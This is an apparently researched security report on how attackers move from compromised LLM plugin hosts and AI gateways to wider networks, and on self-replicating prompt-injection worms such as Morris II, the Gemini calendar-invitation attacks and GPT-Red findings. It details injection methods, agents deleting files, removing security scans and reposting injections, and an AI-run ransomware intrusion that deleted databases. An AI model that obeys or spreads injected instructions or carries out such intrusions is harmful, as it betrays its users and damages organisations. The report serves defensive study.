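Detection helps most when a company runs its assistant on its own servers. An outsider has to question the assistant to learn about its tools, and the company can see those questions and then block the account or look more closely at what the person does next. With a product like Cursor, the attacker can learn about the tools on their own computer, so the victim's monitoring has nothing to detect until the attack itself arrives.

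## From the first machine to the rest of the network

An attacker who can run code on a plugin's host (the machine or container it runs on) gets whatever access the plugin has. That access is often broad, because most plugins exist to connect a model to other systems. TROOPERS's *Breaking the Control Plane*, the summary of a conference talk on attacking MCP servers, describes servers that link models to source code, internal services and local files, often with production credentials. Companies often treat these servers as developer tools and rarely plan for attacks on them as they would for other infrastructure. However, several industries now use MCP in production, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency.

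### The credentials on a plugin's host

An application that calls a commercial model needs a key from the model's provider, and a thief can use that key to run the model at the owner's expense. A plugin that queries a database needs a password. Developers often keep both in a settings file or an environment variable, where any program running under the same account can read them.

Some cloud credentials are long-lived keys stored on the machine. Others are temporary, and programs request them from the cloud provider's metadata service at an address that only the machine itself can reach. With temporary credentials, developers don't have to store a key, but an attacker who runs code on the machine can request the credentials too.

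A plugin that reads a user's calendar or code repositories usually holds an access token, which the user granted by approving the connection. A server with a thousand users may hold a token for each, so one break-in can expose people who have never heard of its operator.

Weaknesses in MCP's official libraries have made these tokens easier to steal and reuse. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious server redirect the exchange in which an application obtains its token. Another flaw (CVE-2026-111771), disclosed on 20 October 2026, affected network servers built with the TypeScript library. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), these servers accepted tokens meant for a different service, so a token stolen from one plugin might also have worked on another. The update fixes this only if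 the server's developer also changes a setting.

The most valuable target is often an AI gateway, a program that gives a company's applications a single connection to many model providers. It needs a key for each provider, and Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that gateways also concentrate cloud credentials. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway. In March 2026 its developers reported a bug that could copy users' keys in plain text into usage logs and monitoring data (LiteLLM, 2026). An attacker could then have found the keys on a monitoring server without accessing the gateway.

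### A simple model of reachability

A short calculation can estimate how far an attacker will get. It starts with the compromised host and the credentials on it, then adds every machine that the attacker can connect to and that accepts one of those credentials. The new machines may hold credentials of their own, so the calculation repeats this step until it adds no more machines.

In symbols, let C₀ contain only the first host, and let K(C) be all the credentials held on the machines in C. Each round then gives

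Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ {m : a machine in Cₙ can reach m, and m accepts a credential in K(Cₙ)}

The calculation only adds machines, so it must stop, and the final set, called the blast radius, is the same whatever order the attacker works in.

Suppose a company has six machines, A to F, that can all connect to one another. A runs a plugin and holds a key to B, a file store. One of B's files contains a password that works on both C, a database, and D, a backup server. E and F use separate credentials that aren't stored on any of the other four.

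| Round | Machines the attacker controls | Credentials the attacker holds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | Key to B |
| 1 | A, B | Key to B, password for C and D |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | No new credential that E or F accepts |

The attacker takes over four of the six machines. If the company removes the key from A, the first round adds no machines and the attacker controls only A. The carelessly stored password is still on B, but the attacker never reads it. If the company leaves the key on A but gives D a new password that isn't stored on B, the attacker takes over three machines and doesn't reach the backups.

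A firewall between A and B would also stop this attack if B accepted connections only from inside the company. It wouldn't help if B were a public cloud service, because the attacker could copy the key and use it from anywhere.

The same model can include default passwords as credentials that every attacker holds from the start. If an internal Langflow server still accepts its default superuser password, for example, the attacker needs only a machine that can connect to it. Some services require no password. Malware from a criminal group called TeamPCP searched the local network for exposed Docker interfaces, according to Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

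The model is crude and can overstate or understate an attacker's reach. It counts a database as lost even if the stolen password can read only one table, and it misses machines that an attacker could enter through a software flaw without any credential. It is mainly useful for finding, before an attack, which of a company's stored credentials gives access to the most systems.

### From a notebook to an internal database

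An intrusion on 10 May 2026 followed this pattern closely. It began with marimo, an open-source notebook for writing and running Python code. Like many LLM plugin hosts, marimo runs code on machines that also hold cloud keys and passwords, though it isn't an LLM plugin itself. Its built-in terminal lacked a login check (CVE-2026-39987), so any visitor could open a shell on the server. Version 0.23.0 fixed the flaw.

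Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes what the security company Sysdig recorded:

1. Within 30 seconds of connecting, the attacker was searching the notebook server's settings files and environment variables, and found two cloud credentials.
2. About an hour later, the attacker used one of them to list the contents of AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's store for passwords and keys, and took a private key for SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote server.
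3. That key opened a bastion, a server that acts as the guarded entrance to an internal network.
4. A file on the bastion contained the password to an internal database. The attacker copied the database's structure and contents.

The work on the bastion took 113 seconds. Clark puts the total time at under an hour, but the times in the same account add up to about 69 minutes, most of it between the first and second steps.

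Every step after the first used a credential from the step before, and none required another software flaw. The best place to stop the attack was probably the notebook's cloud credential. Unless the notebook needed to read an SSH key for the bastion, a least-privilege policy would have denied that request. Detecting the attack by looking for suspicious IP addresses would have been harder, because the attacker spread 12 requests to Secrets Manager over 11 addresses in 22 seconds.

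Clark concludes that an LLM agent was choosing the commands as it went along. One sign was a comment in Chinese, "See what else we can do", in the middle of commands that arrived every few seconds from several addresses. Another was that the commands were formatted so that a program could easily read the results. Clark also argues that the attacker guessed which tables to copy without any evidence on the machine, but this argument is weaker because the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds earlier. An agent makes such an attack faster and easier to carry out, but a person with the same credentials could have reached the same database by the same route.

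### Why a Docker socket amounts to control of the host

A container separates a program from the rest of the machine by giving it its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. Docker's background program, the daemon, creates containers. It usually runs as root, the account that can do anything on the machine, and receives requests from other programs through a special file called the Docker socket.

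Developers sometimes expose the socket inside a container, for example so that an agent can start a fresh sandbox for each task. By default, the daemon doesn't restrict what kind of container a program can request through the socket, so an attacker in the first container can request a second one with the host's whole disk attached and almost none of the normal restrictions. The daemon creates it with root privileges. From the second container, the attacker can read any file on the host, including its keys, and change the host's programs.

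This attack needs no bug in Docker. It works even if the first container is otherwise fully isolated, because the attacker can send commands directly to the Docker daemon, which controls what every container may do. Docker's rootless mode is a partial exception, because its daemon runs as an ordinary user and can grant only that user's rights.

On 29 May 2026, Sysdig recorded an attacker doing this through the same marimo flaw. In *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, Clark (2026) reports that the attacker first ran a single command to check for several ways out of the container. The attacker couldn't use a known Linux kernel flaw but could use the Docker socket, and used it to create a series of containers from an image already on the machine. This avoided a download that a defender might have noticed. The attacker used the containers to read the host's password file and a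 private SSH key, and set one to download and run a second program from the attacker's server.

### From a container to a cluster's credentials

The same check had turned up a Kubernetes token. Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and containers run in small groups called pods. Applications store passwords and keys in Kubernetes as Secrets. By default, Kubernetes also places a token in every pod to identify the pod's service account to the cluster's control server.

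The attacker sent this token to the control server and asked for the Secrets. The service account had permission to read them, so the server returned database logins, Amazon cloud keys, an OpenAI key, SSH keys and the address for posting to a Slack channel. Clark says the attacker obtained the cluster's entire store, but the published script requested Secrets from only one namespace, a division of a cluster, so the evidence supports only the claim that the attacker obtained that namespace's Secrets. Clark doesn't describe the attacker using any of these credentials elsewhere.

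The token route and the socket route were independent, so removing the Docker socket would have protected the host but left the Secrets exposed. An administrator could have protected the Secrets by keeping the token out of the pod or by denying the pod's service account permission to read them. Kubernetes doesn't normally give an application's service account that permission, so someone had probably added it.

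The server may have been a decoy. Clark mentions that the attacker's software followed an instruction planted in an error message, and takes this as evidence that an LLM agent was in control. Few companies would put such a trap on a working server. If Sysdig had built the system to attract attackers, the case is good evidence of how attackers behave but little evidence of how often real companies leave a socket and a powerful token within their reach.

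In 2025, Unit 42 saw suspicious activity that might have been theft of service account tokens in 22% of cloud environments. In one intrusion, attackers used stolen Kubernetes identities to move from a cryptocurrency exchange's production cluster into its core financial systems.

### Plugins that send requests inside the network

An attacker can sometimes reach internal systems without running any code on the plugin's host. Many plugins fetch a web address that the model supplies, and those that don't check it properly are open to server-side request forgery (SSRF), the flaw behind the TicketOracle experiment.

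The most valuable target is usually the cloud metadata service. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026), an advisory on an MCP server called auth-fetch-mcp, explains that the service's reply, including the host's temporary cloud credentials, would come back as an ordinary tool result. The attacker could also explore private addresses on the company's network, or contact programs that accept connections only from the host itself. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* warns that a single mishandled address in an MCP server can give an attacker a foothold in a cloud account.

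In the reachability model, SSRF gives the attacker the host's network access and sometimes one of its credentials, but not the files on its disk. If the metadata service returns a key, the attacker can often use it from their own computer and continue as in the marimo case. Amazon's newer version of the metadata service makes this harder because a program must first get a session token with a different type of request, which a plugin that only fetches pages usually can't send.

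### The same flaw at Google, JPMorgan and two governments

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all of these flaws. The evidence for the fixes, apart from Google's, comes mainly from Mohiuddin himself.

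Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) explains that the toolbox partly checked the values it received but followed redirects without checking where they led. A redirect is a server's reply that directs a program to fetch a different address. An attacker, or a prompt injection, could supply a path that made a permitted server redirect the toolbox to an internal server.

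Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10. The score records no impact on other systems, which is odd because the flaw's main danger is access to them. It also records no known exploitation as of 30 July, when the entry appeared. Google's fix checks addresses against lists of permitted and blocked ranges.

JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools for fetching content. One checked each address against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched any address it was given. According to Stanciuc, JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched an address chosen by the caller, so JPMorgan's changes introduced the flaw. Mohiuddin rated the flaw medium severity.

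Five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings in October, again on Mohiuddin's account.

Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake, and sees the reports as confirmation. The reports show that the mistake occurs in very different organisations, but not how common it is, because Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw and the reports don't include the number of tested servers that didn't have it.

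Estimates of how common SSRF is differ widely. CloudSEK, a security company, cites an analysis by BlueRock Security that found 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers vulnerable, whereas ToFu's survey found only seven such flaws on 273 servers. The two may be counting different things. A tool meant to fetch any web address works as described when it does so, so ToFu would not necessarily report it, but an attacker could still use it to reach the metadata service.

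Blocking the metadata service's address by name isn't enough. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to an internet standards body, describes two ways around such a check. One is a redirect, as in Google's toolbox. The other is DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name points to a harmless public address when the plugin checks it and to an internal address a moment later, when the plugin connects.

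The draft recommends checking the actual IP address when connecting and after every redirect, and restricting the server's outgoing connections in the operating system or container. The restriction still works if a developer forgets a check in one of two tools, as JPMorgan's apparently did. The draft had no official standing and expired on 3 December 2026. It describes attacks that pass from one agent to another, but as a pattern rather than a tested result.

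### LiteLLM in March 2026

Attackers can also use stolen credentials to move from one company's software to its users. TeamPCP did this in March 2026, starting with Trivy, a tool that many developers use to scan their code for vulnerabilities. Trivy's developers had suffered a minor breach in February and hadn't replaced all the exposed credentials. Unit 42 reports that on 19 March, TeamPCP took over one of the project's automated accounts and added malicious code to Trivy's scanning component.

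LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as part of their release process, which is probably how TeamPCP stole their publishing token. On 24 March, the group uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. It had already used other tokens from the Trivy attack to infect 47 other packages in under a minute.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but it advises anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check whether they were affected. The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. Customers using the official Docker image were safe because the image specified exact package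 versions and did not install the new ones.

The malicious code could also spread through a Kubernetes cluster. The Hacker News (2026) describes a component that tried to place a privileged pod on every node. According to Upwind's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Breakdown*, each pod mounted the node's whole disk and installed a backdoor on the node itself. This extends the Docker socket attack to the whole cluster by having Kubernetes create the containers.

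It is much less clear how often this worked. The malware could spread this way only if the stolen token had permission to create privileged pods, though it could still copy credentials without that permission. Upwind's statement that the code "effectively worms through the entire cluster" describes what the code could do. LiteLLM's account doesn't mention spread through clusters, and neither Upwind nor The Hacker News says how many clusters the attackers took over. The same campaign included a program aimed at Iran that could destroy whole clusters, but Unit 42 describes it as a separate payload, so it isn't evidence of damage to LiteLLM's users.

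Estimates of the wider harm are also rough. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but these figures appear in a summary written by AI. Unit 42 says TeamPCP may have taken 500,000 credentials, but that estimate covers the whole campaign, and elsewhere the same report gives 500,000 as the number of infected machines.

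### LiteLLM again in October

LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process after the March attack. On 21 October 2026, the new process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this to a master key that someone at the company had placed in a public code repository in May. The key opened an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed the mistake and removed the file but never cancelled the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). In October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and steal GitHub tokens, including one that gave control over all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

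In the six-machine example, removing the key from A protects the other machines only if nobody has already copied it. Once a key has been public, the company has to cancel it so that B stops accepting it.

The October malware took much the same things as the March version. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) adds that it read the provider keys in the gateway's database and requested temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service. This time the official Docker images also contained the malware. Checking the signature wouldn't have exposed the malicious version, because LiteLLM's release process had signed it.

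The package was on PyPI for less than two hours. Martin cites a figure of about 49,000 downloads from the cloud security company Wiz, though automated systems can download a package many times. Wiz also found that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models each account could use, so replacing keys the next morning would have been too late to prevent this.

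## Attacks that spread from one AI assistant to another

In the marimo and LiteLLM cases, attackers moved laterally by stealing credentials. An attack can also spread to other people's accounts through text. A hijacked assistant writes the attacker's instructions into an email, a document, a code repository or a shared memory file. Another assistant later reads them and passes them on. The attacker needs no password for the second account, because its owner has allowed the assistant to read whatever arrives.

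Security researchers call this kind of attack a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. An ordinary worm usually exploits a software flaw or a user's careless click, while a worm made of text spreads only if a model follows its instructions.

### The conditions for spreading

Suppose an email assistant writes replies automatically and searches old messages for background. An attacker's email is already in the mailbox. Four things have to happen before the attack reaches a second mailbox:

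1. Read: the assistant retrieves the attacker's email while answering someone else.
2. Obey: the model follows the instructions in it.
3. Copy: the reply contains those instructions, complete enough to work again.
4. Deliver: the reply reaches someone whose own assistant is vulnerable and not yet infected.

The expected number of new infections from each infected assistant is

R = n × P(read) × P(obey) × P(copy) × P(deliver)

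Here n is the number of replies the assistant sends before someone removes the attacker's email, and each probability applies only to replies that passed the step before. R is the same kind of number epidemiologists use for diseases, and an outbreak can keep growing only if R is above one.

Suppose an infected assistant sends 20 replies and retrieves the attacker's email for 30% of them. The model follows the email's instructions half the time and makes a working copy in 80% of those cases, and a quarter of the recipients have a vulnerable assistant. Each infected assistant then infects an average of R = 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.6 others. On average, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and the outbreak ends after about 2.5 infections, including the first.

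If three quarters of the recipients have a vulnerable assistant, the same email gives R = 1.8. Starting from one infection, the tenth round alone would add about 357 more if enough uninfected assistants remained. These are averages, so a worm above the threshold can still die out early by chance.

Because the factors multiply, a defender doesn't have to reduce any of them to zero. Removing the email after 10 replies instead of 20 would lower the product from 1.8 to 0.9.

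### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, presented the first worm designed to spread between AI applications this way. They called it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They described its main component, a self-replicating prompt, as

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

G is the model, x is the attacker's prompt, w and y are the text around x, and ‖ joins pieces of text. The model's output contains a payload, such as stolen data, and a copy of x for the next model to read.

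The researchers built their own email assistant and ran it on virtual machines on their laptops to avoid releasing a worm. They filled a mailbox with 50 real emails from one of their accounts, half received and half sent, and added the malicious one. The prompt in that email instructed the assistant to copy the prompt into its replies, along with any email addresses and phone numbers the assistant had read. The assistant then answered each of the 25 received emails using ten different numbers of old emails as background, from five to 50.

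| Model | Old emails supplied | Malicious email retrieved | Prompt copied and data leaked, once retrieved | Infected replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | One in 10–20 |
| Gemini Pro | 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | One in 2–5 |
| Gemini Pro | 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About one in 10 |
| GPT-4 | 5–10 | 5–10% | 100% | One in 10–20 |
| GPT-4 | 15–50 | 10–100% | 30–50% | One in 2–5 |

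With more background, the assistant was more likely to retrieve the malicious email, but the model copied it less reliably, so the worm did best on Gemini with a medium amount of background. The scoring counted a copy only if it was word for word, but a single leaked address or phone number was enough to count as theft.

These rates cover the first three conditions. The researchers assumed the fourth, that the recipient of the reply used a similar assistant. If one reply in ten were infected, an assistant that answered 20 emails would send two infected replies, so R would exceed one only if more than half of the recipients were vulnerable. The researchers tested a single step of this spread, not an outbreak across many mailboxes.

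A second version of Morris II hid the prompt in an image attachment. It targeted applications that use the model's output to choose what to do with a message, so the infected email could trigger its own forwarding immediately, without first having to be retrieved in response to a later email.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a larger evaluation of the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. The same researchers built a detector for replies suspiciously similar to the incoming text. It caught every infected message in their test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones.

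Morris II leaked personal data and sent spam, but didn't run any code. Its success rates are out of date because they were measured on models from early 2024.

### A calendar invitation to Gemini

Morris II's creators used it to attack an application they had written themselves. Two of them later joined a researcher from the security company SafeBreach to attack Google's Gemini web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attack scenarios, most of which began with a calendar invitation that had instructions in its title.

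The user only had to ask Gemini about upcoming events. A calendar agent fetched the titles and passed them to the orchestrator that directs Gemini's agents. Google had tried to contain attacks by keeping each agent's context private and letting only the orchestrator start another agent. But the orchestrator had to read the calendar agent's output, which included the attacker's instructions. The instructions were to wait until the user typed something like "thank you" and then start the agent that controls smart-home devices. In the researchers' demonstrations, Gemini opened a window, switched on a boiler and turned on lights.

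On Android phones, the attack could also start apps outside Gemini. One invitation opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. Others opened a web address that sent meeting titles or an email's subject to the researchers' server. Nassi and colleagues call this on-device lateral movement because the attack moves between agents or apps but stays with the same user. One scenario started a file download, but none ran the attacker's code on the phone.

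One of the 14 scenarios is a worm, which the researchers rated as a critical risk. They describe it only as something attackers could build by stealing a victim's contacts and emailing those contacts the same prompt. The paper demonstrates hijacking and data theft on real products, but not spread from one user to another.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, checking web addresses more strictly and adding classifiers to detect prompt injection. It said it had deployed these defences to all users before the research became public. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although videos show them working on real accounts. Nassi and colleagues estimate that their recommended defences would lower the worst risks to medium, but they based this on rescoring the attacks and did not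 rerun them against Google's fixes.

### Thirty-six attacks compared

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. It uses "promptware" to mean prompts that behave like malware, and divides an attack into seven stages: entry, bypassing the model's restrictions, reconnaissance, persistence, remote control, lateral movement and the final action. No attack in the collection went through more than five stages.

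Lateral movement appears in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. This suggests that researchers are attempting more ambitious attacks. The counts can't show how often criminals attempt them, because the team chose prominent cases and most were demonstrations. The team's definition of lateral movement is also broad enough to include the Gemini attacks, which never left one user's account.

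The following cases from the review carried an attack between agents, products or projects.

| Attack | Target | Where the text came in | How the attack moved on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Infection, October 2024 | Systems with several agents | Web page, PDF or email | From agent to agent | Spread through the system |
| Copilot Backdoor, August 2025 | GitHub Copilot | GitHub issue | Into a software project | Backdoor in the project's code |
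| AgentFlayer, August 2025 | Cursor | Ticket in Jira, a task tracker | From one product to the next | Stolen credentials |
| IdentityMesh, August 2025 | Perplexity's Comet browser | GitHub issue | Into another application | Stolen Gmail data and phishing |
| AgentHopper, December 2025 | Coding assistants | Git repository | Through further repositories | Exponential spread |
| ZombieAgent, January 2026 | ChatGPT | Email or file | By copying itself | Stolen data |

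The review lists remote code execution as the result in five of the 36 cases, but none of those five spread to another person's assistant. The Copilot backdoor came close, since the attacker's code would run wherever someone used the finished software. AgentHopper may belong with the five because it spread through coding assistants, which can usually run commands, but the review lists only the spread as its result.

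ZombieAgent worked against ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that researchers at the security company Radware used the attack to make ChatGPT send a user's private information directly from OpenAI's servers, so the user's own computer showed no sign of a breach. The attack also planted entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory, which kept it active in later conversations.

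The review's table doesn't record which flaws the vendors have fixed.

### Tests from 2026

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models were vulnerable to self-replicating prompts. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker for finding weaknesses in its models, had discovered the prompts in June. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese IT news report, describes the simplest example. A user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. The email contained a hidden request to reply in Spanish and quote the entire message at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the hidden request to the next reader.

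Like the README that recommended a security script, this request looked harmless, since people quote emails in their replies all the time.

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes three other examples that did more damage. In the first, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In the second, a fake note about earlier work led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script, the file that turns source code into a finished program. In the third, a chain of Slack messages drew an agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

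All of these attacks used simulated tools. The email and file attacks targeted research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and the Slack attack targeted GPT-5.5. OpenAI's examples show one agent obeying and copying an injection, but they don't show a second agent obeying the copy. OpenAI now includes self-replication among the attacks it uses in training, and expects later models to resist it better.

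Other researchers have tested longer chains. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports an attack that infected an agent, kept control of it and spread over several hops in a production-scale ecosystem. The agents mistook the malicious instructions for legitimate updates about coordinating their work. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports an attack that spread between different agent frameworks through stored files, without human action. A poisoned file has no effect until an agent reads it. The paper argues that reading a file can be more dangerous for an agent than writing one, the opposite of the usual assumption about protecting a system's integrity.

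*AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*, published by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL on 10 August, found that self-propagating instructions could spread through the ordinary files that agents use as memory. Three days later, Anthropic reported another experiment, in which copies of Claude with conflicting goals decided they were under attack and used self-replicating malware against one another. The malware was a program, so this experiment involved running code, not just passing on text.

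*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) also describes a worm that runs code. An LLM examines each target machine and plans an attack that exploits its software flaws. In a test environment, the worm used public advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. This worm doesn't need an AI assistant on the victim's machine, so the four conditions for a text worm don't apply to it.

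### Agents in business software

Business software is well suited to text worms, because its agents share customer records and message channels and can sometimes start one another. So far, published attacks on these products have mostly stopped at data theft. Cross reports that in September 2026 the security company Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. An attacker could enter text in a company's public sales enquiry form that would hijack the agents processing it and steal customer data, without an employee clicking anything. Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by 19 August.

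An attacker may also be able to add a malicious agent instead of infecting an existing one. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a July finding that a phishing link could have let attackers create malicious agents with ChatGPT's workplace agent builder. As a further step after the hijacking, a malicious agent inside a company could write to the channels that other agents read.

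### Whether a text worm has spread in the wild

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a self-replicating prompt spreading among real users' assistants outside a test. OpenAI said it published its finding because the type of attack was new, not because of an incident.

Attackers have put injections where many agents will read them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents early in 2026, controlled by about 17,000 people. *The rise of Moltbook* cites researchers at Simula Research Laboratory who found hidden prompt injections in 506 posts, or 2.6% of those they sampled. A planted post can reach other agents, which is the first condition for spreading, but the count doesn't show how many agents obeyed the instructions or copied them.

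Email could become a better route for these attacks as more people let AI read their messages. Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, suggests that attackers may already be collecting addresses and waiting for that to happen, but doesn't identify any group doing so. The reasoning fits the worked example above, where the same email went from causing 0.6 new infections to 1.8 only because more recipients had a vulnerable assistant.

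## Ransomware that came in through an LLM framework

Text worms have been publicly reported only in tests, but an attacker has broken into a server for building LLM applications and gone on to demand a ransom. Sysdig, the company that recorded the marimo intrusions, published the case on 1 July 2026 and named the attacker JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) calls it the first documented case of agentic ransomware, meaning that an LLM agent ran the whole extortion. The attack took place in late June, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*.

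### From the Langflow server to the ransom note

The attacker got in through CVE-2025-3248, the flaw in Langflow's code checker, which Langflow had fixed 15 months earlier. The attacker sent every program in the attack through the one endpoint with this flaw.

The agent identified the machine and searched it for database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys to model providers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It also looked for cloud credentials, including those for Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei as well as the large American providers. It copied the database where Langflow stores user records and keys, read the copy, and deleted the files it had made.

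Next, the agent scanned the internal network and tried default passwords on the services it found. One worked on MinIO, an open-source object store that keeps files in named groups called buckets. The buckets held backups, AI models and infrastructure records. The agent downloaded two files whose names suggested credentials, and one contained an access key and its secret. To keep its access, the agent scheduled a task on the Langflow server to contact the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

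The main target was a separate server running a MySQL database and Nacos, a program from Alibaba that stores the settings of an organisation's other services. The agent logged in to MySQL as root, the account with full control of the database. It then attacked Nacos in three ways: it tried a login bypass known since 2021, forged a login token, and wrote a new administrator account directly into Nacos's database. The forged token relied on the default signing key, which many installations never change. This server used a different key, so the agent gave up on the forgery. It eventually logged in with the new account.

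The agent spent about eight minutes checking whether it could use MySQL's file functions to break out of a container. Clark doesn't report that it found a way. The agent then encrypted all 1,342 configuration items in Nacos, deleted the originals and their history, and left a table containing a ransom demand, a Bitcoin address and an email address.

Finally, the agent deleted entire databases. One deletion failed because another database depended on the records, so the agent turned off the check that protects such dependencies and tried again.

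### What a payment could have restored

The agent's program encrypted the victim's settings with a random key, which it displayed once but never saved or sent anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim couldn't have recovered the settings even by paying the ransom.

That may be slightly too strong. The agent was reading the output of its own programs, so the key could have survived in a record of the session if the operator kept one. The program also sent the key to MySQL as part of the encryption command, and a server set to log every command would have recorded it, though MySQL doesn't do this by default. The victim could hardly have relied on either record, and the key would not have restored the deleted databases.

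A comment in the agent's code stated that the data was already backed up to another server. Sysdig found no evidence of this, and that server's address appeared only in the comment. Clark treats the data theft as an unverified claim by the agent. CyberScoop later quoted Clark referring to a staging server "used for the stolen data", but reported no new evidence that the attacker had stolen data.

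### Where the root password came from

Sysdig never saw the agent find the password for the MySQL root account, and Clark says its origin is unknown. CyberScoop reports that a person had probably obtained it in an earlier compromise.

The attacker apparently didn't get the database password from the Langflow server. The database also accepted connections from the internet, so the attacker could have logged in from almost any computer. This limits what we can conclude from the case about lateral movement. Patching Langflow would have protected the Langflow server, but probably not the database.

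The attacker still worked from the Langflow server, and the victim's logs would have recorded that server's address instead of the attacker's. But the case doesn't show that breaking into a company's Langflow server gave an attacker the means to encrypt that company's database.

### Whether an LLM ran the attack

Clark reports more than 600 distinct payloads in what the account calls a compressed window, but doesn't say how long the whole operation took. The number shows only that the attacker used automation, since a conventional script can send thousands of requests. The payloads' behavior is more informative, because they did different things and responded to what earlier ones had found.

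The payloads were also full of comments in plain English explaining each step. One described some databases as "high-ROI", meaning that deleting them would bring a high return. People rarely annotate a command they will use once, but LLMs routinely do. The comments are good evidence that an LLM wrote the code but weaker evidence that it ran the attack, because a person could have asked a chatbot for each program and submitted it by hand.

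The timing makes that unlikely for at least one part of the operation. Nacos stores password hashes, not passwords, so the agent had to compute a hash for its new administrator account.

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Created the account with a computed hash |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tried the default login, and computed a new hash for a simpler password |
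| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and recreated it, computing the hash by another method |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in |

The working 15-line correction came 31 seconds after the failed login. Clark thinks the first method had produced an empty hash, and argues that no person could have read the error, found the cause and written the fix so quickly. A fixed script might retry, but someone would have had to write this particular repair into it in advance.

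The agent's diagnosis was less direct than the figure of 31 seconds suggests. Its first response, after 12 seconds, computed the hash the same way again while also testing a different explanation. The next attempt changed the method. An agent reading results and adjusting its plan would still behave this way, and similar corrections happened elsewhere. For example, when MinIO returned data in an unexpected format, the agent's next program could read it. These corrections are the strongest published evidence, although a person could have intervened between bursts of activity.

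Clark also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read text planted on the target and then did something that made sense only if it had understood the text. This is a good test because a conventional script would ignore such text, but Clark publishes neither the text nor the agent's response, so outsiders can't judge how clear the result was. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, had already combined planted text with response times to look for AI agents among the attackers of a honeypot, a decoy system that records what intruders do. Over about three months, they collected 8,130,731 hacking attempts and identified eight potential AI agents.

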